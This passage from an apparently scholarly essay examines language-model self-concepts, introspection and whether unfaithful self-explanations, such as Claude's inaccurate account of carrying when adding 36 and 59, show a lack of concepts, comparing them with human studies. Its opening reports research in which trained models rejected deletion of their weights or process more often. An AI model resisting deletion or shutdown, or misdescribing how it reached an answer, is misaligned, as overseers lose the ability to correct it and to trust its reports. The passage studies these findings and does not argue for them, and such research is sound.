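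It is also unclear what "I" refers to in such a sentence. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five openly available models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 questions and answers about what it was and what would end it. They removed anything from this training data that stated or implied a preference or an intention.

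The training changed the models' choices. Models that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and models that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. When their resistance to losing something else changed, it usually decreased. Models that identified with their weights answered yes 70% of the time when asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself, while those that identified with the process never did. These were answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, so they may not predict what the models would do in practice.

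The models could draw consequences from their concept of themselves, as something with a concept should. But learning to say "I am my weights" gave them no new information about their weights. A model can therefore have a working self-concept without introspection. Training can also make a self-description accurate by changing the model to fit it. If one of these models predicted that it would object to deletion, it might well be right, but both the prediction and the objection could come from sentences it had learned.

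### Whether training reveals a state or creates one

Someone who takes a wine course learns to report flavours they couldn't report before. They may have tasted those flavours all along and lacked the words, or the course may have changed what they taste. Training a model to report on its concepts raises the same question. Singh and colleagues avoided models with this special training because it may install a new mechanism for the task.

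Macar and colleagues have good evidence that Gemma already had some of the ability. They used 400 concepts to train one fixed set of numbers to add to its activity. Adding them raised detection of 100 other concepts by about 75 points without causing false alarms. Because the numbers were the same on every trial, they couldn't indicate whether researchers had injected a concept or which one. That information must have come from the model's existing activity. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms, which suggests that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts.

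But ordinary posttraining, which wasn't about injected concepts, seems to have created part of the mechanism. Before posttraining, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, and its main gate responded much more weakly to injections. OLMo, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, could tell trials with an injection from trials without one only once its training used pairs of better and worse answers.

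In Li and colleagues' results, the benefit of training varied by task. Llama scored 43.3 on describing its whole activity without training, and 49.7 with it. Training improved its predictions of the effects of changes much more, although some of that gain may come from learning what the questions meant. Llama also needed few examples to learn to describe its features. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets the advantage of starting from a copy of the target as a sign that training brings out an ability the model already has. But it also cites evidence that an explainer can pass standard tests of this kind without access to the target's internals, so a good score doesn't always show that the explainer is reading them.

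Atkinson and colleagues, by contrast, trained models to make choices for characters like Gregor Samsa, but not to report their preferences. In versions that reported their preferences badly, the trained weights that mattered most for choosing were around layer 49 of 64, while those that mattered most for reporting were around layer 38. In versions that reported well, both were around layer 38. When the researchers then trained a smaller model and let only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers change, it reported its preferences much better than when later layers could change too.

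So the models probably had a way of reporting preferences from the start, and it worked once training stored the preferences early enough in the network. These reports may draw on stored knowledge about a character's tastes, without the model monitoring its choices as it makes them. To test whether practice at reporting creates the states a model describes, researchers could identify the state behind a trained report and change it in a copy of the model saved before the practice. If the copy's choices changed, the state was already influencing them before the model learned to describe it.

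## What an unfaithful self-explanation shows about having the concept

Models without special training often describe their own computation badly. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a useful example because researchers have traced much of that computation. We can compare the account with the trace and ask whether the mismatch is a reason to deny that Claude has the concept of addition.

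### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a more readable network, with 30 million features, to imitate parts of the model, and used it to map which features influenced which. They then tested such maps by changing features in the model itself. To find out what the addition features respond to, they measured each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

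For 36 + 59, the map showed two paths:

1. One path uses approximate numbers. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92.
2. The other path uses last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into one for adding a 6 and a 9, which feeds into one for a sum that ends in 5.

The model then combines the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer.

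Like many people, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits, but it gets the tens digit differently. Someone adding in columns carries a 1, which makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8, while Claude gets the 9 from its rough estimate. When asked how it got 95, though, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how it got 95 in that conversation and found the same features at work. So the explanation was right that Claude added the 6 and the 9 separately, but wrong about the carrying.

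The method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers try, and even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. So they could have missed a carrying step, though nothing they found suggests one.

### Whether Claude has the concept of addition

If a concept is an ability, then whether Claude has the concept of addition depends on the range of sums it can do. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in many kinds of text besides arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 was likely to last about 39 minutes and so end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication in 1960, where Claude had to predict the year, 1959 + 36 = 1995. This is good evidence that Claude's ability extends well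 beyond textbook sums.

But these two paths wouldn't be enough for long numbers. To add two ten-digit numbers this way, Claude would have to estimate a sum in the billions to within 5, which is nearly exact. It would need more paths for the middle digits, or need to write out the columns. Carrying works the same way however long the numbers are, so someone who believed Claude's explanation that it carries might expect too much of Claude on long sums.

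Claude does better if having a concept requires giving reasons, leaving aside whether a model can be answerable for what it says. Its explanation describes a correct method that anyone who doubts the answer can use to check it, even though Claude didn't use that method. Still, a single explanation of carrying is modest evidence, because so many texts contain one that Claude could be repeating it. A tester could ask Claude what mistake led a pupil to answer 85. To reply that the pupil forgot to carry, Claude would have to apply the explanation as well as recite it.

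If concepts are representations, the best evidence comes from interventions. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 with one for adding two 9s, the predicted year in the *Polymer* citation changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should. Claude can also use such features for one step of a longer problem. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9", but other features respond to the remaining multiplication, and it answers 27.

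So Claude adds with reusable parts that affect its answers. But each part covers only a small piece of addition, and the researchers don't know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition. It is also unclear how the parts that add are connected to those that explain adding. Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and that a different process produced its circuits for adding. Researchers could suppress the addition features and ask Claude to explain carrying. If it could still explain carrying but no longer add, one might say that it has two concepts, one for adding and one for talking about it.

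An engineer who estimates sums in her head and teaches her daughter to add in columns has one concept of addition and two methods, because she expects both to give the same answer and looks for a mistake when they don't. We could ask whether Claude also expects its two methods to agree. If it got 95 one way and 85 the other for the same sum and saw no conflict, the case for saying it has two concepts would be stronger.

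### Correct explanations and faithful explanations

A faithful explanation can be evidence that a model lacks a concept. Suppose a model answers 95 and explains that it memorised this sum. If that is true, the answer is no evidence that the model can add, and if it memorised every sum, it is a lookup table. But Claude's false explanation about carrying shows that it has some knowledge of addition, though not that it used this knowledge to produce the answer.

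The table shows the possible combinations for a model that sorts poems into haiku and other poems, then explains how it told them apart. "Correct" means the explanation gives the right rule for a haiku. The last three columns show whether each combination is evidence for or against the model having the concept, depending on whether having a concept is a matter of ability, reasons or representations.

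| Verdicts | Explanation | Faithful | Example | Ability | Reasons | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Yes | Counts 5-7-5 and says so | For | For | For |
| Right | Correct | No | Uses another method that works, but says it counted 5-7-5 | For | For | Open |
| Right | Incorrect | Yes | Accepts any poem with three lines and says so | In doubt | Against | Against |
| Right | Incorrect | No | Counts 5-7-5, but says it went by the mention of a season | For | Against | Open |
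| Wrong | Correct | Yes | Counts 5-7-5 and says so, but miscounts | Weakly against | For | For |
| Wrong | Correct | No | Accepts any poem about a frog, but says it counted 5-7-5 | Against | Weakly for | Open |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Yes | Counts 5-8-5 and says so | Against | Against | Against |
| Wrong | Incorrect | No | Accepts any poem about a frog, but says it counted 5-8-5 | Against | Against | Open |

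An unfaithful explanation leaves the representations column open, because learning that a model didn't do what it described doesn't tell us what it did instead. When Claude adds, it is like the model that gets its verdicts right by a method other than the one it describes. A faithful and correct description would have been further evidence that Claude has the concept. Without one, we have less evidence that it has the concept, but no new evidence that it lacks it.

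There is a stronger case against the model that says it counts lines having the concept, even though its verdicts so far are right and its explanation is honest, because it will probably accept a three-line poem with the wrong number of syllables. The unintended rules that models stated for ARC puzzles are similar evidence, if the models really followed them. A potemkin could come from a miscount or from a verdict based on frogs, and these are very different evidence about whether a model has the concept.

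The table simplifies in two ways. Its "against" depends on the narrower view of concepts as rules, but someone who believes that haiku have a 5-8-5 pattern may still share our concept, as Burge's patient shares the concept of arthritis. Explanations can also be partly faithful, as Claude's was.

### People who misreport what influenced them

People also give good reasons that don't explain what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair they judged to be the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewer asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. These people surely had the concept of quality, but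 a difference in quality can't have explained their choice.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". Some of these reasons may have been true, since about half of the students who gave an intended answer would probably have given it without the prompt.

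A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested such reports more systematically. Women read a file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her excellent grades, or mentioned that she had spilled coffee or been in a car accident. They also varied whether the readers expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who hadn't read the file guessed what the effects would be. The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the true effects and the observers' guesses.

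| Rating | Correlation with true effects | Correlation with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The observers were about as accurate as the readers on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people usually explain their judgements from shared ideas about what influences such judgements. These ideas work well for intelligence because the culture has fairly clear standards for what counts as a sign of it. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is much like the test for privileged access in models.

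The readers didn't know what had influenced their flexibility ratings, so their reports about those influences were almost useless. But nobody would infer from this that they lacked the concept of flexibility.

Nisbett and Wilson admit some weaknesses in their experiments. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The passers-by may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection should be about the process of deciding. Someone might know that she compared the pairs and settled on the last one without knowing why it appealed to her. The objection is reasonable and makes the study a poor match for Claude's explanation, which described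 steps.

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, is closer, because people had to describe how they had solved a problem. The problem was to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Most people couldn't think of this until Maier casually set a cord moving, after which they typically found it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even when pressed. Maier had also shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord, a cue he had found useless. Everyone in this group said that the twirling weight had helped and that the real hint hadn't.

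### People who overrate what they can explain

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported a different mistake in 2002, when they found that people overestimated how well they understood mechanisms. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, they had people rate their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, from 1 to 7. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, or of procedures, such as how to cook pasta.

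*Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* considers whether the ratings fell through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. Regression alone wouldn't easily explain why ratings for facts and procedures hardly fell, unless those ratings started out less extreme.

Someone who can't explain how a zipper's teeth lock together still has the concept of a zipper, because they know what it is for and can tell when one is stuck. The study shows how easily we can use a concept, and feel that we understand the thing, without knowing the mechanism. It doesn't show that people's self-explanations are unfaithful, since it is about knowledge of devices and not of one's own thinking.

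*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works, partly because the same question can ask for either. Someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. "How did you get that?" is ambiguous too. A teacher who asks it about a sum usually wants working that justifies the answer, which Claude's reply provides. A tester who wants a process report should ask for one explicitly, though we have little reason to expect Claude to describe its two paths even then.

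### Explanations learned from human text

One could object that the comparison with people fails because a model learned its explanations from us. When Claude says that it carried the one, it is repeating how people describe their arithmetic. On this view, a person who gives a mistaken explanation is at least trying to describe their own mind, while Claude is only continuing a familiar kind of text.

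Nisbett and Wilson's results are a partial reply, because people's explanations also seem to come largely from their culture. If someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the person has asked why people in general enjoy parties. The person's only advantage over an observer may be that they can check whether people they strongly dislike were there. Children also learn to explain addition from teachers and textbooks, and nobody thinks this prevents their explanations from showing that they understand it.

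But the explanations in human culture are about people, so a person who borrows one has a reasonable chance of describing themselves correctly. Someone who learned to add in columns and says that they carried the one is probably right. Claude borrows the same explanation, but its network adds differently. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect models' reports of their own processes to be less faithful than people's, but a much weaker reason to dismiss what those reports show about a model's knowledge of addition.

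A model's reports can also depend on more than human text. Concept injection experiments show that they sometimes depend on the model's internal state, and Li and colleagues trained models on descriptions of internal activity that no human could have written from experience.

### Deciding on the basis of a concept

Claude's explanation is probably more useful to a pupil learning to add than a faithful one would be. But faithfulness matters when we claim that a model decided something because of a concept. A juror may understand reasonable doubt and still vote to convict because he dislikes the defendant, so having the concept doesn't show that he used it to decide.

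Lindsey and colleagues describe a medical case where the concept did guide the answer. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Claude had to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that her condition suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that it had also represented.

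Claude's explanation named a concept that influenced its choice. The explanation would have been less faithful if Claude had claimed to weigh every symptom equally, because the pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure. The researchers stress that this is a single textbook case and doesn't show that people can trust models' medical answers without an expert.

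In another case, a 45-year-old man was tired and short of breath and had swollen ankles. Claude asked about chest pain and explained that the answer would change how urgently he needed to be assessed. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, both contributed. But the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had weighed the two conditions against each other, or whether its knowledge that one of them is immediately life-threatening had affected its choice. A doctor can agree that chest pain was a good thing to ask about, but nobody yet has the evidence to say that Claude asked because of the urgency.

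Changing the case is often the easiest way to get such evidence, but it can fail when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a message contains a threat and is written in a dialect, and either would be enough for a model to flag it. If a tester removes only one, the model still flags the message, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that neither mattered. The tester would have to remove both, then restore each separately, to find out that the dialect alone was enough.
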